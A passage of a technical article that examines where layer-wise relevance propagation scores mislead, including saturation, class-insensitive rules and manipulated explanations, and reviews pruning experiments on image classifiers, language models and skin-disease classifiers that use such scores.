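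Removing a neuron also has to mean setting its activation to zero. If the engineer replaces the activation with the group's average, ā, the output falls by (aᵢ − ā)wᵢ, which averages to zero over the group. A neuron with the same large activation for every patient may have the highest relevance, even though replacing its activation with the average would not change the output for any of them.

In earlier layers, even zeroing a neuron can have a different effect from the one its relevance predicts. The network from the previous section has f = 2h1 + h2 − h3 and h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2). If we treat x1 and x2 as two neurons in an earlier layer, then at (2, 1) the output is 4 and each neuron has a relevance of 2.

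| Removed | Relevance | Output afterwards | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The prediction is right for x2 because h3 stays active as x2 shrinks to zero. It is wrong for x1. As x1 falls from 2 to 1, the output drops by 1. Then h3 switches off and the slope doubles, so the output drops by 2 as x1 falls from 1 to 0. Relevance multiplies the initial slope by the whole distance, so it doesn't account for the change in slope.

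In a deep network, then, a neuron's relevance equals the effect of zeroing it if every later ReLU stays on or stays off while the neuron's activation shrinks to zero. The last row of the table is right for another reason. If the network has no biases and no connection bypasses the layer, zeroing the whole layer makes the output zero, so the layer's total relevance equals the effect of removing all of it.

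Biases remove this guarantee and can make individual errors very large. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10 in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. When its input is 10.1, its output is 0.1, and the basic rule assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. Removing the input lowers the output by only 0.1. At an input of 9.9, the output and the relevance are both zero. The same neuron can thus have a relevance of 0 for one patient and 10.1 for another whose output is almost identical, and a few patients just above the threshold can dominate a group's average.

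### Two units that back each other up

The opposite error, a score that is too low, is more dangerous for pruning. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a small network:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v)

When u = v = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the hidden neuron is off and f = 1. The hidden neuron contributes nothing to the output, so it receives no relevance and passes none to u and v. All the relevance goes to the output's bias. The ε-, γ- and αβ-rules give the same result because they also assign no relevance to a zero contribution.

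| Units present | Output | Relevance of u and v | Scores relative to a zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| v only | 1 | v: 0 | v: 1 |
| Neither | 0 | – | – |

Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Pruning every unit with zero relevance therefore destroys the prediction. Recalculating relevance after each removal does not prevent this, because v still has zero relevance once u is gone, even though the whole output now depends on v.

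*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classes such failures as saturation, where the gradient carries no local information in the region being examined. The last column shows the results of two methods that use information from outside this region. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value on a reference input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. With zero as the reference, both assign 0.5 to each unit, and after u is removed they assign 1 to v. An engineer who recalculated the scores after removing u would therefore see the danger of removing v as well.

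A score of 0.5 does not predict the effect of removing one unit. Both methods assign 0.5 to each unit in a backup pair, where removing either unit alone has no effect, and in the network f = (u + v)/2, where removing one unit halves the output. One number per unit cannot describe a backup pair, because it cannot represent both the individual effects of 0 and the joint effect of 1.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result about scores for input features. For moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, any method that is both complete (its scores add up to a difference in output) and linear, such as integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. The result doesn't cover LRP as a whole, because many of its rules are not linear in the function they explain. The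 paper suggests defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which also suits the backup pair. For an engineer, that means removing the candidate units together and measuring the output.

### What conservation leaves open

A stricter definition of relevance may not settle which scores are right. Even conservation, the rule that scores add up to the output, needs a qualification. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a function that always returns the same nonzero number c. No input affects the function, so every input should score zero, but then the scores cannot add up to c. LRP avoids the contradiction by treating the bias as an extra neuron. In the backup pair, this neuron is assigned all the relevance, leaving none for the two units that sustain the output.

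Bach and colleagues suggested an additional constraint on the order of the scores. If a neuron has positive relevance and its inputs sum to a positive value, an input with a larger positive contribution should receive at least as much relevance as an input with a smaller one. This rules out some absurd ways of dividing the relevance but does not determine the exact scores.

Two networks that compute the same function show how much remains open. For non-negative u and v, the backup pair can also take this form:

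f = ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(u + v − 1)

At u = v = 1, the two hidden neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and f is again 1. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores the negative contribution and assigns 0.5 each to u and v. It assigned zero to both in the first version of the network, even though removing u, v or both has the same effect in either version. The basic rule assigns zero both times because its scores depend on the gradient, which depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it.

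Deep Taylor Decomposition is the best-known attempt to also derive the rules from a deeper principle. It approximates each neuron's relevance with a linear function around a "root point", a set of activations in the layer below at which that relevance is zero. Different root points yield different rules, including the γ-rule and the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found no principled way to choose among them. They proved that the method reduces to a form of gradient times input if the root points stay constant near the input. If the root points vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation.

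The approximation also requires the root point and the input to lie in the same linear region, where the gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a small random network with 1,000 inputs. Under the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, but the theory requires all of them to. The network was untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee this condition.

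*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) derives the αβ-rule, among others, as the unique solution of an optimisation problem. The solution is unique only after one chooses a reference pattern for how relevance flows through the network. A different reference gives a different rule, which also conserves relevance.

### Scores that barely depend on the class

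The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, often called the z⁺-rule, divides relevance only among positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that the more layers relevance passes through under this rule, the less its distribution depends on the output it came from.

A network with two neurons per layer illustrates the mechanism. Suppose each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in that lower layer. The explanation of class 1 starts with relevances of 1 and 0, and that of class 2 with 0 and 1.

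| Layers passed | Relevances for class 1 | Relevances for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

Each layer mixes the scores, so after three layers the explanations for the two classes are almost the same. Negative shares keep them distinct, but also make the scores larger and more erratic. If each neuron passed on shares of 150% and −50%, as the basic rule allows, the scores after three layers would be 4.5 and −3.5 for class 1, and −3.5 and 4.5 for class 2.

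For larger layers, the shares form a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The choice of class can then change the size of the scores but not their proportions. Convolutional layers mix relevance only between nearby positions in the image, so convergence across the whole image takes more layers.

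To measure the effect, they replaced the relevances in a late layer with two random vectors, passed both backward and compared their directions at each layer. They used 200 images and several image networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For most methods the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the z⁺-rule was within a millionth of 1. The measurement covers every layer, so it applies to hidden neurons as well as pixels.

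| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge, because positive and negative scores can influence each other |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Among the fastest to converge |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Still converges |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less strongly on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule in dense layers, αβ-rule in convolutional layers | On VGG-16, the class affects the coarse pattern but not the detail; on ResNet-50, convergence remains |

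The theorem is no reason to distrust the scores that Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues compute for language models, because their ε is tiny. The γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. The tissue-image study in the previous section combined rules much as the last row of the table does, so its early-layer scores may have the same weakness.

The z⁺-rule can erase the difference between two classes' scores in early layers, so a researcher who compares the classes on the same images could wrongly conclude that the same early neurons matter for both. Contrastive LRP, a variant that subtracts one explanation from the other, makes the remaining difference visible but does not stop the scores from converging.

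Comparisons between demographic groups have another problem. The vector is fixed only for a given input because it depends on that input's activations. If photographs of dark and light skin activate different early neurons, those neurons can have different average relevances even when positive and negative effects in later layers cancel and the difference doesn't affect the diagnosis. The relevance contrast then mostly reflects how the photographs differ. An engineer can check for this by computing relevances for a different diagnosis on the same photographs. If the contrast stays almost the same, it reveals little about the original diagnosis.

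### Randomising the weights

Another check changes the network instead of the class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the resulting heatmaps with the originals. In one version they randomised layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and in the other they randomised one layer at a time. A heatmap that stays the same when the network has lost what it learned cannot be much use for debugging the network. Sixt and colleagues ran the first version on VGG-16, and the methods that converged in their other experiment again produced nearly unchanged heatmaps.

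Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) prove in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that, in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the z⁺-rule and similar methods send back a signal roughly proportional to the input. The heatmap looks sensible because it resembles the input image. They argue that such maps represent the input information a network uses, not a score for each input.

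Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended LRP against the test. (Several of them are among its inventors.) On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they blurred the regions with the highest scores and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Several LRP variants did clearly better than the gradient methods that win the randomisation test. They trace the disagreement to three flaws:

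- The test rewards noise. It usually measures the similarity of two heatmaps by an index that is close to zero for unrelated random patterns, so an explanation made of noise gets an excellent score.
- Randomising a layer may barely change the network. In ResNet-34, connections that bypass the layer carried much of the signal, and the logits before and after were strongly correlated. A faithful explanation should then stay similar too.
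- Large activations tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose that one set of neurons has activations ten times as large as those of another set of equal size. By their theorem, the smaller activations have only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the larger ones.

Other studies found that the test's outcome depends on the set-up. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a method that had failed the original test passed on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the researcher randomises the weights. Binder and colleagues add that integrated gradients fails when the comparison ignores the signs of the scores and passes when it keeps them. They recommend using the test only to check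 whether an explanation responds to the parameters, not to rank methods.

These objections are convincing against the ranking, but they don't apply to the class-insensitivity result, because explaining a second class doesn't require randomizing the trained network's weights. Sixt and Landgraf later examined a model that answers questions about pictures of simple objects and found that its z⁺-heatmaps looked the same for the correct answer, a wrong answer and a different question.

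The argument about large activations also applies to neuron rankings. If strongly active neurons tend to receive high relevance whatever the later layers do, a relevance ranking may partly repeat an activation ranking, so experiments should compare the two. Relevance does have one provable advantage over activation, because under the basic rule it doesn't depend on how a neuron is scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large, but doesn't change its relevance or the network's function.

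### Models altered to mislead

Some changes alter relevance while preserving every prediction. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. The first layer's bias compensates for the shift, so the outputs are identical, but LRP produces different heatmaps. Shifting the activation of a neuron inside the network can also change its relevance. For example, suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer is active for every input and has an outgoing weight of 2. Adding 10 to its activation and subtracting 20 from the output's bias leaves the function unchanged but raises the neuron's relevance by 20. Setting the neuron to zero then lowers the output by 20 more than before, while replacing its activation with its average has the same effect as before.

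Scores based on a single logit are easy to manipulate too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily. In the two-class example from the previous section, adding 5h1 to both f and g would raise the relevance of h1 to f at (2, 1) from 4 to 14, although h1 would still have no influence on which class wins. Explaining the difference f − g avoids the problem because the added function cancels.

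*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on the image network VGG19. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. The experiment used gradient-based heatmaps, but the argument also applies to LRP.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, went further and made the explanations resemble a chosen target. Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans by a weighted sum of gender (weight 0.9) and income (weight 0.1). The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the sum without changing any real applicant's score, because this term is zero for all of them. For a male applicant,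 coded as 1, with an income of 1 in rescaled units, the contributions are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. Gender looks negligible, and checking conservation would not reveal the change because the contributions still add up to 1.

The general theorem assumes that real data occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Training determines a network's output on this surface, but not how the output changes in the many directions that lead off it. So for any classifier and almost any desired heatmap, there is another classifier that produces that heatmap and agrees with the first on all the data. The theorem covers LRP with the ε-rule. In the experiments, Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose heatmaps, including those from LRP with the z⁺-rule, showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations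 via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) had already shown that retraining a model can make its explanations misleading, with a slight loss of accuracy.

Projecting the explanation onto the surface of the data removes most of the manipulation, but estimating that surface takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

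All this work by Anders and colleagues concerns input heatmaps, and only part of it applies to neurons. Suppose gender, income and taxes were three neurons in the last hidden layer. The same alteration would give them the same scores as before, but the scores would now correctly predict the effect of removal, since zeroing the income neuron would lower the output by 400.1. The altered network makes the same predictions as the original while intact but responds very differently to pruning, so unusual neuron scores can describe it accurately.

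Two networks can therefore make the same predictions but have different neuron scores or respond differently to ablation. An engineer cannot transfer a ranking from one network to another merely because both diagnose the same patients correctly. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) shows that deliberate retraining can also lower the ranks of important channels in an image network, though it uses a different ranking method. None of these results establishes that ordinary training produces misleading scores, which would have to be tested by removing the neurons.

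## Pruning experiments: which units a network can do without

A pruning experiment uses relevance scores to decide which units to remove from a network, then measures how much worse the network performs. The researcher runs LRP on a set of reference samples, averages each unit's relevance over them, ranks the units and removes the lowest-ranked. The researcher then tests the smaller network and keeps removing units and testing until performance collapses. The better ranking for finding units the network can do without is the one that allows more removals before the collapse.

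Three choices affect the result of a pruning experiment. The researcher can remove all the selected units at once, or remove a few at a time and recalculate the scores after each step. They can rank units across the whole network, or rank them within each layer and remove the same fraction from every layer. They can also fine-tune the network afterwards, which means training the remaining weights a little more. Fine-tuning can repair the damage from a bad selection, so experiments without it are a better test of the scores.

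### Image classifiers

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues introduced LRP as a pruning criterion in *Pruning by Explaining* (2019). They used the z⁺-rule in every layer and started each backward pass from 1 instead of the logit, so that every reference sample counted equally, however confident the network was.

The researchers began with small networks that sorted points in a plane into two or four classes. Each network had 3,000 hidden neurons, and they removed 1,000 of them in one step. They compared LRP with weight size, which needs no reference samples, and with two gradient-based scores, repeating every test 50 times with new samples. With one reference sample per class, removing the neurons with the smallest weights did the least damage. With five per class, LRP was already better than weight size, and the gradient-based scores didn't catch up even with 200 per class.

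LRP and weight size picked very different neurons to remove, although both preserved the networks' decisions well. Of the 250 neurons that LRP ranked lowest, between 0.2% and 9.8% were also among the 250 with the smallest weights, depending on the task. Two random selections of 250 would share about 8%. The full sets of 1,000 would overlap more, even by chance. A network with this many spare neurons evidently has many sets that can be removed, so finding one set does not show that its neurons are the only redundant ones.

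In larger networks, Yeom and colleagues removed convolutional filters. A filter detects one small pattern wherever it occurs in the image, so they summed its relevance over all positions. In their first experiments, they fine-tuned the network after removing each 5% of the filters. On a collection of scene photographs, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 88.3% before pruning. After 55% of its filters were removed, its accuracy was 85.4% with LRP and 80.3% with the best alternative ranking. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, however, all four rankings gave final accuracies of about 93%, within half a percentage point of each other and higher than the unpruned network's 91%.

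The choice of ranking method mattered much more without fine-tuning. In one test, the researchers chose three of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, deleted the outputs for the other 997, and used ten images per class as reference samples. At the pruning rates where the gaps were largest, accuracy averaged over 20 random choices of classes was higher with LRP than with the weight-size ranking by 27 percentage points on VGG-16, 48 on ResNet-18 and 30 on ResNet-50. In another test, ten pictures of cats and ten of dogs were enough to keep the accuracy of telling the two apart close to 100% while the networks shrank.

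In two of 20 runs of the cat-and-dog test, VGG-16's accuracy dropped when about half the filters were gone, then quickly recovered as pruning continued. Yeom and colleagues investigated but found no explanation. Whatever the cause, the damage from losing a filter must have depended on which other filters remained, and a single score per filter cannot represent that.

*Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, by several of the same researchers, searched for the LRP rules that work best for pruning and tested whether to start with the most negative units or those closest to zero. The highest pruning rates came from keeping both signs and removing the units closest to zero first. The table gives the largest percentage of units that the researchers could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy on three ImageNet classes, with a margin of about 3 points. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer.

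| Network and unit | Tuned LRP | z⁺-rule, as in Yeom and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| ViT-B-16, neurons in linear layers | 57 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 66 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

The other columns are only informative when compared with the random column, because a high pruning rate can simply mean that the network has many units it can do without. Pruning with the z⁺-rule removed 44% of a transformer's attention heads, but random selection did at least as well, and integrated gradients did worse than random.

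The tuned figures are somewhat inflated, because the search chose its rules by their results on the same kind of pruning test. Without any tuning, the ε-rule still allowed the removal of 49% of the transformer's neurons and 64% of its heads. A mixture of rules known to give good image heatmaps for this transformer allowed the removal of 51% of each, so a rule that passes tests on pixels may rank internal units poorly. The weak results of the z⁺-rule fit the proof that it loses information about the class in early layers, though these experiments didn't test that explanation.

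Some compression methods have since used relevance to decide how precisely to store the weights, as well as which ones to delete, as *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) mentions.

### Language models at half their size

Researchers pruned language models using other attribution methods before they used LRP. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) scored neurons separately for each task, ranked them within each layer and removed the lowest-scoring ones without retraining. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues then applied LRP to individual weights, using the ε-rule with AttnLRP's treatment of attention.

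For general compression, the researchers removed half the weights in every row, so each neuron lost half its incoming connections. They ranked weights by the magnitude of their mean relevance over 128 2,048-token passages of web text, and repeated the experiment with three different draws of passages. Without fine-tuning, they then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

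The main competitor was Wanda, an established pruning method with a very simple score:

score of a weight = |w| × ‖x‖

Here w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the size of the activation it multiplies, measured as the square root of the sum of its squares over all the tokens in the reference samples. A weight of 0.1 on an activation of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 2 on an activation of size 1 scores 2. Wanda needs no backward pass, but its formula doesn't include the output, so a weight that carries a strong signal scores high even if later layers ignore the signal.

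| Weights removed by | TinyLlama: perplexity | TinyLlama: accuracy | Llama-2-7B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Llama-3-8B: perplexity | Llama-3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.98 | 48.7% | 5.48 | 59.7% | 6.13 | 63.9% |
| Weight size | 24.42 | 41.4% | 16.13 | 51.3% | 206.82 | 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 | 45.5% | 6.94 | 55.9% | 9.86 | 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85 | 44.7% | 7.14 | 54.7% | 9.82 | 55.2% |

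LRP and Wanda both did far better than pruning by weight size, and Wanda was slightly ahead of LRP in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, perplexity on Llama-3-8B, the gap of 0.04 is within the sampling error. So in this experiment, tracing every weight's contribution to the output worked no better than a formula that ignores the output. LRP was also slower and used more memory, taking about five seconds and 60 gigabytes per passage on TinyLlama, compared with one second and 5 gigabytes for Wanda.

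LRP improved with more text. With 8,192 passages, its perplexity on TinyLlama fell to 11.35, better than Wanda's 11.52 with 128. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wanda's software ran out of memory above 1,024 passages and couldn't be tested on 8,192. Still, LRP's scores varied more from passage to passage than Wanda's, so averaging over more passages should help LRP more.

All of these removals hurt performance. Even the best pruned version of Llama-2-7B predicted text noticeably worse than the original, and removing more than half the weights usually caused a steep decline. Whether a unit is dispensable therefore depends on how much decline is acceptable and how it is measured. On Llama-3-8B, for example, LRP and Wanda were level on perplexity but almost two points apart on accuracy.

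### Smaller circuits for one task

A network should need fewer of its parts if it only has to perform one narrow task. Researchers call a set of parts that is sufficient for a task a circuit. They often test methods for finding circuits on indirect object identification, in which the model has to predict "Mary" after reading text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

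Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues looked for this circuit in OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They computed scores on six sets of 128 such sentences, then removed more and more units or weights while tracking accuracy on the task. In the feed-forward blocks, LRP found smaller circuits than Wanda, gradients or activation size did. This makes sense because relevance is computed backward from the word the model has to produce, while Wanda's score depends only on the weights and their inputs.

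However, the comparison paired each method's scores with the ranking procedure that worked best for it. LRP ranked weights across all layers, while Wanda ranked them within each row. When every method had to remove the same fraction of weights from each row, Wanda performed best. Using LRP's scores without its global ranking may therefore not produce the smaller circuit.

All the methods did badly on attention heads. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues concluded that the heads in OPT-125M all have to work together on this task. This does not carry over to other models. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that attention was pruned much more heavily than feed-forward blocks in Llama 3.2-1B for the same task, although it used a different method to select the parts.

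Attribution scores also tend to fail when heads work together. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) studied attribution patching, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of replacing an activation. At high pruning rates, it discarded the S-inhibition heads, which help the model avoid repeating "John" by acting on other heads. Gu and colleagues therefore use the scores only for a first selection that keeps many connections. A slower method then chooses among these by comparing the reduced network with the full one. The combination ran 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, matched their faithfulness to the full model and kept the S-inhibition heads.

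### Removing what toxic replies depend on

Pruning can also target units that a model would be better off without. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues collected 93 prompts to which OPT-125M gave replies that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on Perspective API, an automatic rater of toxicity. They then removed the neurons whose relevance on these prompts most exceeded their relevance on 128 passages of general web text.

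Removing 100 neurons from the first layer of the feed-forward blocks, about 0.3% of the neurons there, lowered average toxicity and barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text. Selecting the neurons with Wanda or gradients worked less well. The effect varied by prompt, and only the average toxicity clearly fell.

The published plot of these individual effects shows the same 93 prompts that the researchers used to select the neurons, and the paper reports no test on held-out prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model would be less toxic in response to new prompts. The replies also started near the top of the toxicity scale, so almost any change to the model's answers would tend to lower the average. Removing 100 random neurons would show how much of the drop came from this, but the comparison doesn't include that test. LRP did better than Wanda and gradients, which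 is some evidence that the choice of neurons mattered.

A companion experiment targeted repetitive text, using 53 prompts whose replies had distinct tokens making up less than half the total. After the researchers removed about 7,000 weights, 0.03% of those in the same layers, the replies became more varied on average and perplexity again changed little. But some of the prompts were instructions such as "Repeat this forever:", for which repetition is arguably correct. Measuring perplexity on encyclopaedia articles wouldn't show whether the model could still repeat something when asked.

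Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of correction needs reference samples that separate the unwanted behaviour from general abilities. The same problem arises with demographic groups.

### Low relevance and proof of inactivity

A low relevance score shows only that a neuron contributed little to the predictions for the reference samples. In a ReLU network, one can sometimes prove the stronger claim that a neuron outputs zero for every input in a region, as with the stably inactive neurons in the first section. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) does this for regions that describe particular kinds of people.

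Fairify checks whether a network is individually fair, meaning that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex, always receive the same prediction. A program called a solver looks for a pair of people who violate this property or proves that no such pair exists. Because each ReLU can be on or off, a network with n neurons can require the solver to consider 2ⁿ cases. Fairify therefore divides the possible inputs into regions, such as people in their eighties who work 51 to 60 hours a week, and, for each region, deletes the neurons that are off throughout it before the solver starts.

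"Sound pruning" begins with interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron's sum is 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2. The sum is largest when a = 1 and b = 1, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the ReLU is always off. If b could fall to 0, the upper bound would be 2 and would no longer prove this, which is why smaller input regions allow more pruning. Each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's and become looser with depth, so a solver then checks each neuron that the bounds leave undecided.

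Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, which predicted income, credit risk or a customer's response to a bank's marketing. Sound pruning removed an average of 11% to 96% of the neurons across a network's regions, depending on the network. In one region of an income model, it removed 86%, and within 22 seconds the solver found two people who differed only in race but received different predictions. Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks in half an hour each, whereas the solver alone settled one network in 30 hours.

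When the solver runs out of time, Fairify falls back on heuristic pruning. It runs 1,000 simulated inputs through the network and lists the neurons that never switch on. It then removes those whose recorded values are also below the 5th percentile of the values for active neurons in the same layer. Biswas and Rajan observed no loss of accuracy, but the simulation doesn't prove that the removed neurons are always off. A neuron that stays off for 1,000 random inputs could still switch on for up to about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way (at 95% confidence). Fairify also draws its inputs evenly from all permitted combinations of attributes, while real applicants are not spread evenly across them.

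Each kind of evidence permits something different:

| Evidence | What an engineer may do |
|---|---|
| Proof that the neurons are off throughout a region | Delete all of them together for inputs in that region, without further testing. Every output stays the same, including for people who appear in no dataset. |
| Neurons off in simulation | Delete them and treat the result as a new network. A fairness proof for it does not cover the original, so Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned version. |
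| Low relevance on reference samples | Propose the units for removal, then remove them together and measure the damage. |

A neuron proven inactive across the region has zero relevance for every input in it, since it contributes nothing. But a neuron with zero relevance can still be strongly active, like the two units that back each other up.

Proof cannot identify a neuron that is active for everyone but redundant because other neurons do the same job, and much of what LRP removes from large networks may be of this kind. Proof also requires a region defined by a range for each input. Such ranges work for age and working hours, but no set of ranges for pixel values picks out photographs of dark skin.

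### What a successful removal establishes

When a pruned network performs almost as well as before, it can do without the removed units as a group for the task, measure and inputs tested, but each unit may still have affected the output on its own. Suppose two neurons contribute +5 and −5 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one shifts it by 5. If two units instead back each other up, the network can do without either one but not both.

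Testing units one at a time doesn't solve this. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each attention head by how much the model's loss on a task rises when that head alone is masked. This measures the head's effect directly instead of relying on attribution, but a head would still look dispensable if another could compensate for it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that in models that reason step by step, the effects of single neurons cancel, so causal importance can't be localised to sets of fewer than about 100 neurons.

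In the same study, pruning neurons by their importance for the token that states the final answer made reasoning accuracy collapse but barely changed perplexity. A researcher who checked only perplexity would have concluded that the network could do without the removed neurons.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, ResNet-18 could lose 41% of its filters when it had to distinguish three classes, but only a few percent when it had to distinguish all 1,000. Most of the filters it didn't need for the three classes were therefore necessary for other classes.

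Overall accuracy can hide a pruned network's failure on one group of people. Suppose a skin classifier is right for 90% of patients in every group, and an engineer prunes it with a target of retaining 95% of that accuracy, which is 85.5%. If one group makes up 5% of the test set, the pruned classifier could be wrong about every patient in that group and still meet the target, as long as its accuracy for everyone else stayed at 90%.

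## Experiments with demographic groups

Fairness experiments have to measure performance on each group separately, because overall accuracy can hide a failure on one group. Ghadiri and colleagues did this with XTranPrune, which uses relevance to prune a skin-disease classifier so that it performs more equally across skin tones. Other researchers have looked for the neurons behind unequal predictions by comparing activations, following gradients, or removing neurons and counting the errors. Relevance scores are only worth using here if they identify those neurons better than these other methods do.

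### Pruning a skin-disease classifier

Ghadiri and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, a vision transformer called DeiT. One learned to diagnose skin conditions, and the other to tell lighter skin (types 1 to 3 on the Fitzpatrick scale) from darker skin (types 4 to 6). They aimed to remove the parts of the first network that correspond to the parts of the second that detect skin tone, except those the diagnosis depends on.

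The units are attention entries. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and an attention entry is the weight that one head gives to one patch when it updates another. An entry's score is its relevance times the gradient of the output with respect to it, with negative results set to zero. One round of pruning has four steps:

1. Run both networks on 500 batches of training images and average each entry's score in each network.
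2. In every head of the diagnosis network, protect the 80% of entries that matter most to the diagnosis.
3. Of the other 20%, prune the two-fifths whose counterparts in the skin-tone network have the highest scores. This removes 8% of all entries. (Ghadiri and colleagues put it at about 477,000 of 2.8 million, but that would be 17%.)
4. Measure how equally the pruned network treats the groups, and continue until this stops improving.

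The measure in the last step is equality of opportunity. For each diagnosis, the researchers calculate the share of true cases the network finds in each skin-tone group, then divide the lowest share by the highest. If it finds 90% of malignant tumours in one group and 60% in another, the ratio is 0.67. They average the ratios over all diagnoses, so a network scores 1 if, for each diagnosis, it finds the same share of cases in every group.

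The experiments used two collections of photographs. Fitzpatrick17k has 16,012 images labelled by skin type and sorted into benign tumours, malignant tumours and other conditions. PAD-UFES-20 has 1,493 usable images and six diagnoses. The table includes versions of the method that use a different score for the entries, and an unpruned ResNet18, an older type of image network.

| Network | Fitzpatrick17k: overall F1 (%) | Worst-group F1 (%) | Equality of opportunity | PAD-UFES-20: overall F1 (%) | Worst-group F1 (%) | Equality of opportunity |
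|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, unpruned | 76.06 | 58.58 | 0.628 | 62.89 | 55.84 | 0.562 |
| Pruned by attention maps | 73.33 | 54.07 | 0.590 | 61.91 | 57.02 | 0.560 |
| Pruned by gradients | 59.72 | 54.03 | 0.663 | 48.19 | 26.54 | 0.352 |
| Pruned by plain LRP | 73.24 | 68.58 | 0.745 | 61.88 | 53.28 | 0.524 |
| XTranPrune | 73.51 | 69.13 | 0.790 | 62.01 | 57.03 | 0.624 |
| ResNet18, unpruned | 74.26 | 68.46 | 0.639 | 63.67 | 26.03 | 0.369 |

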